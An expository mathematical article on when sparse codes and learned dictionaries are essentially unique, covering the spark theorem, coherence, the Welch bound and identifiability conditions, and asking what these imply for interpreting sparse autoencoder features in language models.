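# When sparse codes and dictionaries are unique, and whether sparse autoencoder features are

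## Superposed features and the meaning of a unique decomposition

Sparse dictionary learning is a method for finding a set of building blocks, called atoms, such that each vector in a dataset is a weighted sum of only a few of them. There are usually more atoms than the vectors have dimensions. Neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers have applied the method to photographs and sound recordings since the 1990s. More recently, researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks have applied it to language models, mostly through a tool called the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

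In these applications, people often name the atoms and draw conclusions from them. In doing so, they assume that the data essentially determine the atoms. If two quite different sets of atoms account for the same vectors equally well and equally sparsely, a name given to one atom may describe an accident of the fitting procedure. Mathematicians have worked out conditions under which the set of atoms is essentially unique. It is less settled whether the insides of neural networks meet those conditions.

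### Activations, features and superposition

A neural network turns its input into an output through a series of layers. The intermediate result at each layer is a list of numbers called its activation. In Pythia-160M, a small open language model often used in this research, each word or word fragment produces an activation of 768 numbers per layer. A single number often does not track one recognisable property of the text. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

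One proposed explanation is that the properties correspond to directions in the space of activations, and that these directions need not line up with single neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe this idea in detail in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Each property, or feature, has its own direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each weighted by how strongly it is present. This is usually called the linear representation hypothesis. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) passed a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both through a vision network, and the first two activations added up to roughly the third. Over ten further examples, the effect was statistically clear in the activations and absent in the raw pixels. The experiment illustrates the hypothesis, but ten examples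 are weak evidence for a claim about features in general.

A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more than d features by using directions that partly overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained a very small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the network represented only the two most important ones. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

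Features with overlapping directions interfere, since reading along one direction also picks up its neighbours. This interference stays low when features are rare, because they seldom occur together. It is lower still in large spaces, where the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. These arguments make superposition plausible in real language models but don't demonstrate it there, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

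### The model, and what it can never determine

The hypothesis has a compact mathematical form. Let x be an activation with d entries. Put the m feature directions side by side as the columns of a matrix D, the dictionary. Then

x = Dz = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where d₁ to dₘ are the atoms and z is the code, the list of m coefficients for this particular activation. The support of z is the set of atoms with non-zero coefficients, and z is k-sparse if there are at most k of them. The dictionary is overcomplete when m exceeds d. All N samples share one dictionary, and each has its own code. Real activations also contain an offset and a remainder that no sparse sum captures, but the theory starts from the exact version.

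A small example with d = 2 and three atoms, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (1, 1), shows most of the difficulties. The code z = (2, 0, 3) gives x = 2d₁ + 3d₃ = (5, 3).

Now list the atoms in the opposite order and reverse the code to match. The sum is still (5, 3). Or double d₃ to (2, 2) and halve its coefficient to 1.5, and again nothing changes. Flipping the sign of an atom and of its coefficient does no harm either. Because the same change works for every sample at once, more data cannot help. In matrix form, for any permutation matrix P (which reorders entries) and any diagonal matrix S with no zeros on its diagonal (which rescales them),

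Dz = (D S⁻¹ Pᵀ)(P S z).

At best, then, a decomposition is unique except for these changes. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give a definition by which a dataset has a unique sparse coding if every other k-sparse coding of it differs only by a reordering and a rescaling that are the same for all samples. From here on, we call such a coding "essentially unique".

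The leftover freedom is harmless, and conventions remove most of it. Giving every atom length one fixes its scale, and requiring non-negative coefficients fixes its sign. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) normalises the atoms of its SAEs to length one to stop training from lowering the penalty on large coefficients by lengthening the atoms and shrinking the coefficients.

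### Why extra columns lose information and sparsity can restore it

The same three atoms also produce an ambiguity that no convention removes. The vector (5, 3) equals 2d₁ + 3d₃, 5d₁ + 3d₂, and 5d₃ − 2d₂. Each code uses a different pair of atoms, so if the atoms were named as features, each code would indicate that a different pair of features was present.

This happens because d₁ + d₂ − d₃ = 0, so adding any multiple of (1, 1, −1) to the code leaves x unchanged. Every matrix with more columns than rows allows such changes. With d rows and m columns, they form a space of at least m − d dimensions. For 768-dimensional activations and a dictionary of 4,096 atoms, there are at least 3,328 independent ways to change a code without changing the activation. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a three-dimensional object and its flat shadow, since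 many objects can cast the same shadow.

Sparsity helps because most of the altered codes are not sparse. If only one atom can be active in the example, the only code for (4, 4) is 4d₃, since no two of the three atoms point along the same line. If two atoms can be active, codes are no longer unique, as we saw with (5, 3). For codes to be unique, they must be sparse enough for the dictionary. The exact requirement, called the spark condition, is that no two different k-sparse codes give the same vector.

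When this fails, no decoder can make up for it. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three atoms in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with non-negative coefficients. A simple decoder recovers a single active feature exactly, but three equally active features cancel to zero, which is the same activation as when no features are active.

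The dictionary has a similar problem. For any invertible m × m matrix M, x = (DM)(M⁻¹z), so a different dictionary with different codes gives the same data. Elhage and colleagues remark that "cat" and "car" seem like real features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" seem like mixtures. Both pairs reconstruct the data equally well, but an input with only a cat in it needs one coefficient with the first pair and two with the second (half the sum plus half the difference). If most inputs contain only one of the two, sparsity favours the first pair.

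Hillar and Sommer prove more generally that, for k below m, the only invertible matrices that turn every k-sparse code into another k-sparse code are those that reorder and rescale its entries. This does not prove that dictionaries are unique, because a real dataset contains a finite number of codes and another dictionary need not have the form DM. It does explain why uniqueness should be defined only up to order and scale.

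### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE is a small neural network that learns a dictionary and a way of computing codes at the same time. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes the two most common designs. In the older one, the encoder computes z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c), where W is a learned matrix, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Dz + b. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. The penalty pushes many coefficients to zero, but it also shrinks the ones that remain. The TopK design drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest encoder outputs, so the researcher sets the number of active atoms directly. Both encoders compute the code in one pass, with an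 affine map followed by a sparsifying step, whereas classical per-sample sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every activation. SAEs can be very large (Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million atoms on activations from GPT-4), but the researcher chooses the number of atoms, m, so it doesn't estimate how many features the network has. An "SAE feature" is a learned atom together with its coefficient, and the question is whether it corresponds to a feature of the network.

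### Four separate questions

Whether SAE features are unique is really several questions with different answers. One is whether an activation has only one k-sparse code in a given dictionary D. The answer depends only on D and k, and it comes from compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements.

Another question is whether the N samples alone determine a single dictionary, up to order and scale. The answer depends on the codes as well as the atoms. An atom that is never active does not affect the data. Two atoms that are always active together in a fixed ratio are indistinguishable from one atom equal to their weighted sum. A dictionary can therefore satisfy the spark condition and still be impossible to determine from a poor set of samples.

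Proving that a decomposition is unique does not provide a way to find it. Barin-Pacela and colleagues, who separate uniqueness of codes from uniqueness of dictionaries, add that such guarantees are only as useful as the optimisation procedure used to find the solution. SAE training uses gradient descent and a restricted encoder on a problem with many poor solutions.

Finally, good reconstruction alone does not show that a dictionary matches what the network uses. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by spreading atoms densely over the whole space, yet reveal no structure. The survey by Shi and colleagues grades claims about features on a six-level scale. Identifying a feature's direction is one level, and showing by intervention that the feature drives behaviour is another, which requires different evidence. Cunningham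 and colleagues intervened on a language model by replacing some SAE coefficients with those from a sentence containing a different name, then measured how closely the model's predictions matched its predictions for that other sentence. Shifting the predictions by a given amount took fewer edits with SAE features than with principal components, a standard non-sparse decomposition. This is good evidence that the directions influence the model's predictions, but it has little bearing on uniqueness, since a different dictionary might have passed the same test.

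### Measuring whether two decompositions agree

Experiments evaluate decompositions by recovery or consistency. Recovery is agreement with a known true dictionary. Consistency is agreement between models trained independently on the same data, usually from different random starting points. Nobody knows the true dictionary of a real network, so recovery can be measured only on synthetic data, and experiments on real networks rely on consistency. Two runs that agree can still share an error. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls consistency a "bare minimum" because two runs that yield different candidate mechanisms cannot both be correct.

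The first measure is dictionary similarity. An algorithm pairs each atom of one dictionary with one atom of the other so that the total absolute cosine similarity is as large as possible, and the score is the average over the pairs:

similarity(D, D′) = (1/m) · max over matchings π of Σⱼ |cos(dⱼ, d′π(j))|.

A perfect match scores 1. A score of 0.6 means the typical angle between matched atoms is more than 45 degrees, which Nelson and colleagues count as essentially unidentified in 768 dimensions. Even random dictionaries score above zero, because the matching picks out the best pairs. Among 12,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to any given atom will have a cosine of about 0.15 with it by chance.

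The second measure, code agreement, keeps the same pairing and compares the coefficients that the two models assign to the same inputs. Nelson and colleagues use the overlap of supports (the number of atoms active in both codes divided by the number active in either) and the size of the difference between the codes. Others correlate the coefficients of each matched pair across many inputs and average the correlations.

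Two models can have identical dictionaries but low support overlap. Suppose both have learned the three-atom dictionary exactly, but one codes (5, 3) as 2d₁ + 3d₃ and the other codes it as 5d₁ + 3d₂. Their dictionary similarity is 1, but their supports share one atom out of three, an overlap of one third. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, given any continuous k-sparse encoder, there is another that reconstructs just as accurately but activates different atoms on some inputs.

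Milder versions occur in practice. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained a ReLU SAE on synthetic data built from 3,072 known atoms. It scored 0.983 on the dictionary and 0.833 on the coefficients. With 12,288 true atoms, a TopK SAE scored 0.181 on the dictionary, which is barely above chance, and 0.023 on the coefficients.

The original papers use the abbreviation MCC for two different scores. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) use it for "mean correlation coefficient", a dictionary score equal to the matched cosine similarity defined above. Their PW-MCC compares two learned dictionaries, and their GT-MCC compares a learned dictionary with the true one. Choi and colleagues use MCC for "mean coefficient correlation", a code score, and call their dictionary score DCS. Their usage is closer to that of the wider literature on recovering hidden variables. In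 *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026), for example, MCC is the average absolute correlation between true and estimated variables after matching. An MCC of 0.8 therefore measures different things in Song and colleagues and in Choi and colleagues, and the example of the two models shows that a perfect dictionary score guarantees nothing about the codes.

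## When a sparse code is unique for a known dictionary

When the dictionary D is known, the basic theorem on the uniqueness of codes takes only a few lines of linear algebra.

### The spark theorem

A set of atoms is linearly dependent if some weighted sum of them, with weights not all zero, equals zero. The spark of D is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set. For the atoms d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (1, 1), the spark is 3, because no two are parallel but d₁ + d₂ − d₃ = 0. A single pair of parallel atoms among thousands lowers the spark to 2 but usually doesn't change the rank, which is the largest number of linearly independent atoms.

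*From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) states the theorem as follows: if x = Dz and z has fewer than spark(D)/2 non-zero entries, then every other code for x has more non-zero entries than z.

To prove it, let z′ be another code for x. Then D(z − z′) = 0, so the non-zero entries of z − z′ mark a dependent set of atoms, and there must be at least spark(D) of them. An entry of z − z′ can be non-zero only where z or z′ is non-zero. Hence

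(non-zeros in z) + (non-zeros in z′) ≥ spark(D).

If z accounts for less than half of the total, z′ must account for more than half.

If the spark is 2k or less, a smallest dependent set can be split into two groups of at most k atoms each. Moving one group to the other side of the equation gives two k-sparse codes for the same vector. The spark condition therefore holds exactly when the spark exceeds 2k. In the two-dimensional example, d₁ + d₂ = d₃, so the vector (1, 1) has a code with one atom and another with two. The one-atom code is the sparsest, as the theorem requires (1 is less than 3/2), but the theorem doesn't guarantee that two-atom codes are unique, which is why (5, 3) could have three of them.

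Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most d + 1. Bruckstein and colleagues note that a matrix with independent Gaussian entries reaches this maximum with probability 1. SAE studies in 2026 used d = 768, m = 4,096 and k = 40. A generic dictionary of that shape has spark 769, so every code with up to 384 active atoms is the sparsest code for its activation, and k = 40 is far below that limit.

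### Why nobody computes the spark

A trained dictionary is not drawn at random, so we would like to check its spark directly. For k = 40, this means checking that every set of 80 of the 4,096 atoms is linearly independent, and there are about 10¹⁷⁰ such sets.

Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property*, proved that computing the spark is NP-hard, so a shortcut is unlikely. Researchers had long asserted this without proving the general statement. The proof starts from the clique problem, which is to decide whether a network contains a group of points of a given size in which every pair is linked. Tillmann and Pfetsch build a matrix with one column per link. The top rows, one per point, mark the two ends of each link, and the rows below contain numbers chosen to avoid accidental dependencies.

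To look for a clique of five points, the construction adds four of these extra rows. Such a clique has ten links but only five points, so its ten columns have non-zero entries in just 5 + 4 = 9 rows and must be dependent. Tillmann and Pfetsch show that, conversely, a minimal dependent set of ten columns can come only from such a clique. A fast method for finding small dependent sets would therefore also solve the clique problem quickly, and with it every other problem in NP.

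Hardness in this sense concerns the worst-case matrices, so a small dependent set can still be easy to find in some matrices. There is no known efficient general way to show that a matrix has no such set.

### Coherence as a substitute

The coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms, needs only about 8.4 million comparisons for 4,096 atoms, which a computer does in moments. It also gives a lower bound on the spark. Suppose p atoms of length one satisfy c₁d₁ + … + cₚdₚ = 0, and let c₁ be the largest weight in absolute value. Taking the inner product of both sides with d₁ gives

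|c₁| = |Σⱼ cⱼ⟨dⱼ, d₁⟩| ≤ (p − 1) μ |c₁|,

where the sum runs over the other p − 1 atoms. So p is at least 1 + 1/μ, and the same holds for the spark. A code is therefore the sparsest possible whenever

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

In *The Sparsity Gap*, Tropp (2010) traces this bound to Donoho and Huo, who proved it for dictionaries made from two orthonormal bases, and to Gribonval and Nielsen, who proved it for all dictionaries. Donoho and Elad then derived it from the spark.

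An overcomplete dictionary can't have arbitrarily small coherence, because there are too many atoms for the space. To see how small μ can be, add up the squared inner products of all ordered pairs of atoms. Each atom paired with itself contributes 1, and the remaining m(m − 1) pairs contribute at most μ² each. The same total is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of DᵀD. At most d of those eigenvalues are non-zero and they sum to m, so their squares sum to at least m²/d. Rearranging m + m(m − 1)μ² ≥ m²/d gives the Welch bound:

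μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1))).

For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, the right-hand side is about 0.0325. Even if a dictionary's coherence were this low, (1 + 1/μ)/2 would be about 15.9, so coherence could guarantee uniqueness only for codes with at most 15 active atoms. With 4,096 random atoms, the closest pair typically has a cosine of about 0.19, which lowers this limit to 3, although the spark of the same dictionary guarantees uniqueness for up to 384 active atoms. To guarantee uniqueness at k = 40 from coherence alone, 4,096 atoms would need at least 2,474 dimensions.

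Part of the gap arises because the proof assumes that all the overlaps are as large as the largest one and that they add up instead of cancelling. For some dictionaries, this does happen. *Steiner equiangular tight frames* (Fickus, Mixon and Tremain, 2010) constructs dictionaries that meet the Welch bound but contain small dependent sets. Its first worked example has 16 atoms in 6 dimensions, and every pair has an absolute cosine of 1/3. The atoms form four blocks of four, and the atoms in each block sum to zero. The spark is 4, exactly 1 + 1/μ, whereas a generic dictionary of that shape would have spark 7. No proof that uses only μ can therefore improve the bound for all dictionaries. The example also contradicts a remark by Bruckstein and colleagues that dictionaries meeting the Welch bound have the highest possible spark. *Kirkman Equiangular Tight Frames and Codes* (2013) extends the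 result to some dictionaries built from Fourier matrices.

### Finding the code

Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard in general, but Bruckstein and colleagues show that two simple methods are guaranteed to find it without an exhaustive search when k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

Orthogonal matching pursuit builds the code one atom at a time. At each step it adds the atom best aligned with the part of x that is still unexplained, then refits all the coefficients chosen so far. Suppose the atoms have length one, and let a be the largest absolute value of any coefficient in the true code. At the first step, the atom with that coefficient has an inner product with x of at least a(1 − (k − 1)μ) in absolute value, since each of the other k − 1 active atoms can reduce it by at most aμ. An inactive atom's inner product is at most akμ in absolute value. The algorithm therefore picks an active atom if 1 − (k −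 1)μ > kμ, which is the coherence condition again. The same argument applies at every later step.

The other method is L1 minimisation, also called basis pursuit. Among all codes with Dz = x, it picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. This is a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently. To see why it works, let h be any non-zero vector with Dh = 0, so that z + h is another code for x. By the inner-product argument used for the spark, no single entry of h accounts for more than a fraction μ/(1 + μ) of the total absolute size of h. Under the coherence condition, any k entries together account for less than half. Adding h to a k-sparse z can reduce the L1 norm only through entries on the support of z, and by at most their total absolute size in h. The other entries of h increase the norm by their full absolute size, which is larger, so z has the smallest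 L1 norm.

L1 minimisation usually returns a single answer even when sparsity does not determine one, and that answer may be wrong. If d₃ in the two-dimensional example is rescaled to length one, the three two-atom codes for (5, 3) have L1 norms of about 6.2, 8 and 9.1. L1 minimisation returns the first, which uses d₁ and d₃. If the activation arose as 5d₁ + 3d₂, this code has the wrong support. The result also depends on the lengths of the atoms. If d₃ were very short, it would need a large coefficient, and the L1 penalty would discourage its use. Bruckstein and colleagues therefore weight the coefficients by the lengths of the atoms.

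The one-pass encoders of SAEs use neither method, which has a cost of its own even when the sparsest code is unique.

### Noise and the restricted isometry property

Real activations are never exact sparse sums, and the spark doesn't show whether a code is stable under small errors. For example, suppose a dictionary contains the atoms (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) and a third atom in another direction. Its spark is 3, the maximum in two dimensions, so every one-atom code is unique. But adding (0, 0.01) to the first atom, a change of 1% of its length, produces the second atom, so the support of the one-atom code changes completely.

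Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten (2010), in *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations*, make this precise. Let the noise have length at most ε, and suppose we choose the sparsest code whose reconstruction error is at most δ, with δ at least ε. The difference v between this code and the true one has at most 2k non-zero entries, and ‖Dv‖ ≤ δ + ε. If σ is the smallest factor by which D can shrink a vector with 2k non-zero entries, then

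‖v‖ ≤ (δ + ε)/σ.

When the spark exceeds 2k, σ is positive, so every k-sparse code is stable, meaning that its error grows at most in proportion to the noise. But σ can be very small. It is about 0.007 in the example with two nearly parallel atoms, which can multiply errors by about 141. In 768 dimensions, two codes with 384 active atoms each can together involve 768 atoms. A random square matrix of that size typically has a smallest singular value of the order of 1/768, and the worst choice of 768 atoms from 4,096 would have a far smaller one. The figure of 384 is therefore algebraically correct but too sensitive to noise to rely on with measured activations.

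Coherence gives a usable value of σ only in the narrow range of k that coherence guarantees cover. *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* (Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov, 2006) shows that sufficiently sparse codes in incoherent dictionaries are stable, with √(1 − μ(2k − 1)) replacing σ in the bound. For a dictionary at the Welch bound in our example, this multiplies δ + ε by at most about 1.2 when k = 5 and about 4.2 when k = 15.

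The restricted isometry property (RIP) asks for good behaviour directly. A dictionary has the property of order s with constant δₛ if

(1 − δₛ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Dv‖² ≤ (1 + δₛ)‖v‖²

for every vector v with at most s non-zero entries. If δ₂ₖ is below 1, no 2k atoms are dependent, so the spark condition holds. A smaller constant adds that codes which differ a lot produce activations which differ a lot. Bandeira, Fickus and colleagues (2012), in *The road to deterministic matrices with the restricted isometry property*, quote the central theorem. If δ₂ₖ < √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414 and the noise has length at most ε, then minimising the L1 norm over codes that reconstruct x to within ε gives a code whose distance from the true one is at most a constant times ε. One efficient method thus handles every k-sparse code, with noise included.

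Random matrices have the property with many more active atoms than coherence arguments can guarantee. Candès and Tao proved results of this kind for matrices with Gaussian or random ±1 entries. Hillar and Sommer state the requirement as d ≥ C k log(m/k) for some constant C, so the number of dimensions needs to grow only slightly faster than the number of active atoms. Coherence arguments require it to grow like k², so in d dimensions they cover only about √d active atoms. Researchers call this limit the square-root bottleneck. In 2012, Bandeira and colleagues knew of only one explicit, non-random construction that got past it, and only slightly.

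This theorem does not cover k = 40 for a random dictionary of 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions. The dimension is well above k log(m/k), which is about 185, but the constants matter at this size. By the standard estimate from random matrix theory, 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions stretch squared lengths by factors ranging from about 0.46 to 1.75. Since δ₈₀ depends on the worst set of 80 atoms, it is at least about 0.75, well above the theorem's limit of 0.414. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so L1 minimisation may still succeed on most activations. For a trained dictionary, one cannot settle the question by computing the constant, since Tillmann and Pfetsch prove that computing it, or even certifying a given value, is NP-hard too.

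| Guarantee for every k-sparse code (d = 768, m = 4,096) | Dictionary | Largest k |
|---|---|---|
| Unique, from the spark | Random | 384 |
| Unique and found by L1 or matching pursuit, from coherence | At the Welch bound, μ ≈ 0.0325 | 15 |
| Unique and found by L1 or matching pursuit, from coherence | Random, μ ≈ 0.19 | 3 |
| Found by L1 despite noise, with the RIP constant bounded by coherence | At the Welch bound | 6 |

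### Worst cases and typical cases

All the guarantees in the table cover every support and every choice of coefficients, including ones that an adversary might pick. A dictionary in four dimensions shows how special the bad cases can be. Let the first four atoms be the coordinate directions e₁ to e₄, and let the other four be

h₁ = ½(1, 1, 1, 1), h₂ = ½(1, −1, 1, −1), h₃ = ½(1, 1, −1, −1), h₄ = ½(1, −1, −1, 1).

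The coherence is 1/2, which guarantees uniqueness only for k = 1. A code with two active atoms may not be unique, since e₁ + e₃ = h₁ + h₂ = (1, 0, 1, 0). Tropp describes a large-scale version, called the Dirac comb, in which a row of √d evenly spaced spikes is also a sum of √d sine waves when d is a perfect square.

Changing one coefficient gives 2e₁ + e₃ = (2, 0, 1, 0), which has no other two-atom code. Writing it using only h atoms takes all four of them. The plane spanned by e₁ and e₃ meets the plane spanned by h₁ and h₂ in a single line. Ambiguity between these pairs arises only on that line, and coefficients drawn from a continuous distribution land on it with probability zero.

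Tropp develops this observation into a theory of generic signals, in which the active atoms are linearly independent and their coefficients come from a continuous distribution. A different set of atoms can then represent the signal only if its span contains the entire span of the original atoms, not just a line or plane within it. If the original support S and the alternative support T share no atoms, a second representation requires |S| + |T| > 1/μ in the worst case and |S| + |T| > √|S|/μ for generic signals.

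Suppose a dictionary of our size did reach the Welch bound. With 40 active atoms, the worst-case rule requires two representations to use more than 30.7 atoms in total. The original 40 already exceed that, so the rule excludes nothing. The generic rule requires a total above 194, so a representation that avoided all the original atoms would need at least 155 others. Another of Tropp's theorems covers overlapping supports, and it implies that any other 40-atom representation must almost surely share at least 39 of the original atoms. This is close to full uniqueness, but it depends on a nearly ideal dictionary. With the coherence of 0.19 typical of random atoms, neither generic bound excludes anything at k = 40, so the guarantee of uniqueness for a random dictionary comes from the spark instead.

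If the support is also random, much weaker conditions on the dictionary suffice. Tropp considers dictionaries whose rows are orthogonal and equally long and whose coherence is below a constant divided by log m. If the support is chosen uniformly at random and has at most a constant times d/log m atoms, a generic signal on it has a unique sparsest code, except for a fraction of supports of order 1/m. This result builds on his earlier *On the conditioning of random subdictionaries* (2008), which got past the square-root bottleneck by studying random sets of atoms instead of arbitrary ones. *Restricted isometry property of random subdictionaries* (Barg, Mazumdar and Wang, 2015) studies a corresponding version of RIP that applies to most supports rather than all. *Where is Randomness Needed to Break the Square-Root Bottleneck?* (2010) obtains the same d/log m scale with less randomness when one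 part of the dictionary is much less coherent than the whole.

These results still don't cover dictionaries with some nearly parallel atoms, because a uniformly random support is likely to include such a pair. Schnass (2026), in *Conditioning of incoherent sub-dictionaries sampled from a coherent dictionary*, draws supports at random but rejects any that contain two atoms with a cosine above a chosen cut-off. The remaining supports are well conditioned with high probability up to an expected size of order d/log m, however coherent the full dictionary is. The theorem has explicit constants. In the running example, with d = 768, m = 4,096 and an expected support of 40, its upper bound on the probability of failure is above 100,000, so it guarantees nothing at this size. The theorem describes scaling in very large dimensions.

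For SAEs, the harder assumption to accept is that the supports are random. Features in a language model presumably don't occur together at random, and two nearly parallel atoms may well be active on related inputs. Typical-case theory makes it plausible that most 40-atom codes are unique in a well-spread dictionary, but we can't use it to show that a particular SAE's codes are unique unless we know how their supports arise.

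### Repeated and opposite atoms

Some failures of uniqueness can be spotted without a hard computation, the most extreme being a dictionary that contains the same atom v twice. Its spark is 2, and 3v has the codes (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 2) on the two copies. Giryes and Elad (2013), in *Can we allow linear dependencies in the dictionary*, use repeated atoms to distinguish recovering a vector from recovering its code. In their main experiment, each atom in one half of a 2,000-atom dictionary was a combination of three atoms from the other half. L1 minimisation, applied to random linear measurements of sparse sums of atoms, recovered the vector in most cases but almost never recovered its code. Recovering the vector is enough for compressing or denoising a signal, but interpreting the active atoms requires the code.

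A pair of opposite atoms, v and −v, also has spark 2, because v + (−v) = 0. If coefficients can take either sign, the spark condition fails at k = 1, so 3v can be written as 3 times the first atom or −3 times the second. Many SAEs allow only non-negative coefficients, which restores uniqueness for codes with one active atom. The only such code for 3v is (3, 0), and the only one for −3v is (0, 3).

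The ambiguity returns when two atoms can be active. The codes (3, 0), (4, 1) and (5, 2) are all non-negative and all give 3v. The code (3, 0) is still the unique sparsest one, and it also has the lowest L1 penalty, but it may not match the features that produced the activation. If both features were present with strengths 5 and 2, the activation contains only their difference, and neither sparsity nor non-negativity can recover the two separate values.

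More generally, subtract one non-negative k-sparse code from another that gives the same activation. The result is a vector h with Dh = 0, at most k positive entries and at most k negative ones. Conversely, any non-zero h of this kind splits into two such codes. Without the sign restriction, ambiguity requires only that h have at most 2k non-zero entries in total. Non-negativity therefore helps when the signs in a dependency are lopsided:

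- For opposite atoms, h = (1, 1) has two positive entries and no negative ones, so it causes trouble from k = 2 instead of k = 1.
- For the four atoms that sum to zero in the dictionary of Fickus and colleagues, h = (1, 1, 1, 1), and that dependency is harmless until k = 4 instead of k = 2.
- For repeated atoms, h = (1, −1), and non-negativity doesn't help at all.
- For e₁ + e₃ = h₁ + h₂, there are two entries of each sign, and the ambiguity at k = 2 remains.

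This analysis does not strictly apply to atoms that are only nearly opposite, because even a tiny change of angle can raise the spark back to its maximum, but they cause a similar problem. If two atoms have a cosine of −0.99, raising both coefficients by 1 changes the activation by only about 0.14, so a large change in the code can cause only a small reconstruction error.

Opposite pairs are also a natural arrangement for a network with fewer dimensions than features. The toy network of Elhage and colleagues used two such pairs when each feature was absent 80% of the time. If the features occur independently, both members of a given pair are present in 4% of inputs, and on those inputs the network keeps only the difference between their values.

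## When the dictionary itself is unique, and how much data that takes

The spark condition concerns codes in a known dictionary. In SAE training, the samples have to determine the atoms as well.

### Atoms that always occur together

Suppose the atoms d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1) are active in exactly the same samples, in varying proportions. They are perpendicular, so every code is unique once we know them. But three different dictionaries reproduce the samples (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 1) exactly:

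| Sample | Code with atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) | Code with atoms (1, 1), (1, −1) | Code with atoms (3, 1), (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.625, 0.125) |
| (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1.5, −0.5) | (0.125, 0.625) |
| (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 0) |

Any other two non-parallel vectors in the plane would fit as well, and more samples of the same kind wouldn't narrow the choice. In a larger dictionary, every other atom could be exactly right while the data still didn't determine which two vectors in the plane these were. Sparsity doesn't favour the true pair either, because the pair (3, 1) and (1, 3) needs only one atom for the last sample, while the true pair needs two.

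Requiring non-negative coefficients rules out the pair (1, 1) and (1, −1), because (1, 2) would need a negative coefficient. It still allows every pair whose non-negative combinations include all the samples. If the ratio of the true coefficients stays between 1/3 and 3, the allowed pairs include (3, 1) and (1, 3), as well as wider pairs such as (4, −1) and (−1, 4).

Minimising an L1 penalty selects one of these pairs, but not necessarily the true one. Among atoms of length one, the penalty is lowest for the pair with the smallest angle between them that still has every sample between them. For (2, 1), the coefficients add up to 3 with the true atoms and to about 2.37 with (3, 1) and (1, 3) rescaled to length one. A wrong pair therefore has a lower penalty than the true one unless some samples consist almost entirely of d₁ and others almost entirely of d₂.

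The dependence can also run in one direction only. Suppose an atom dᵢ for "poodle" is active only when an atom dⱼ for "dog" is, while "dog" also occurs without "poodle". For any number c,

zᵢdᵢ + zⱼdⱼ = zᵢ(dᵢ + c dⱼ) + (zⱼ − c zᵢ)dⱼ.

The right-hand side uses no more atoms than the left, so we can't tell from the data whether an atom is "poodle" or "poodle" plus any multiple of "dog". Requiring non-negative coefficients rules out only some of these alternatives, because both new coefficients are always non-negative when c is negative.

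A dataset can determine its dictionary only if, for each atom, the supports that contain it have no other atom in common. If this condition fails, no number of samples can make up for it. Given a set of codes, one pass over the data is enough to check the condition.

Near failures matter too. If "dog" is active in 99.9% of the samples that contain "poodle", only one "poodle" sample in a thousand is evidence against the altered atom. In that sample, the altered dictionary needs an extra atom to cancel the unwanted "dog". If the only rule is that each code has at most k active atoms, even that sample is evidence only if it already uses all k.

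### Making every support visible

One way to guarantee uniqueness is to have every possible support occur in enough samples to be identifiable, the approach taken in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006). Any k atoms span a subspace of at most k dimensions, and all samples with that support lie in it. For k = 2, three samples with the same support lie in one plane, whereas three unrelated vectors normally don't. In principle, we can therefore find the supports by searching for groups of k + 1 samples that fit into k dimensions. The atoms lie where these subspaces intersect. For example, the plane of d₁ and d₂ meets the plane of d₁ and d₃ in the line through d₁.

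Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, summarise the conditions of the theorem as follows:

- The dictionary satisfies the spark condition.
- For each set of k atoms, the subspace they span contains at least k + 1 samples, any k of which are linearly independent.
- No other k-dimensional subspace contains k + 1 samples.

Let C(m,k) be the number of ways to choose k atoms from m. The theorem then needs (k + 1)·C(m,k) samples.

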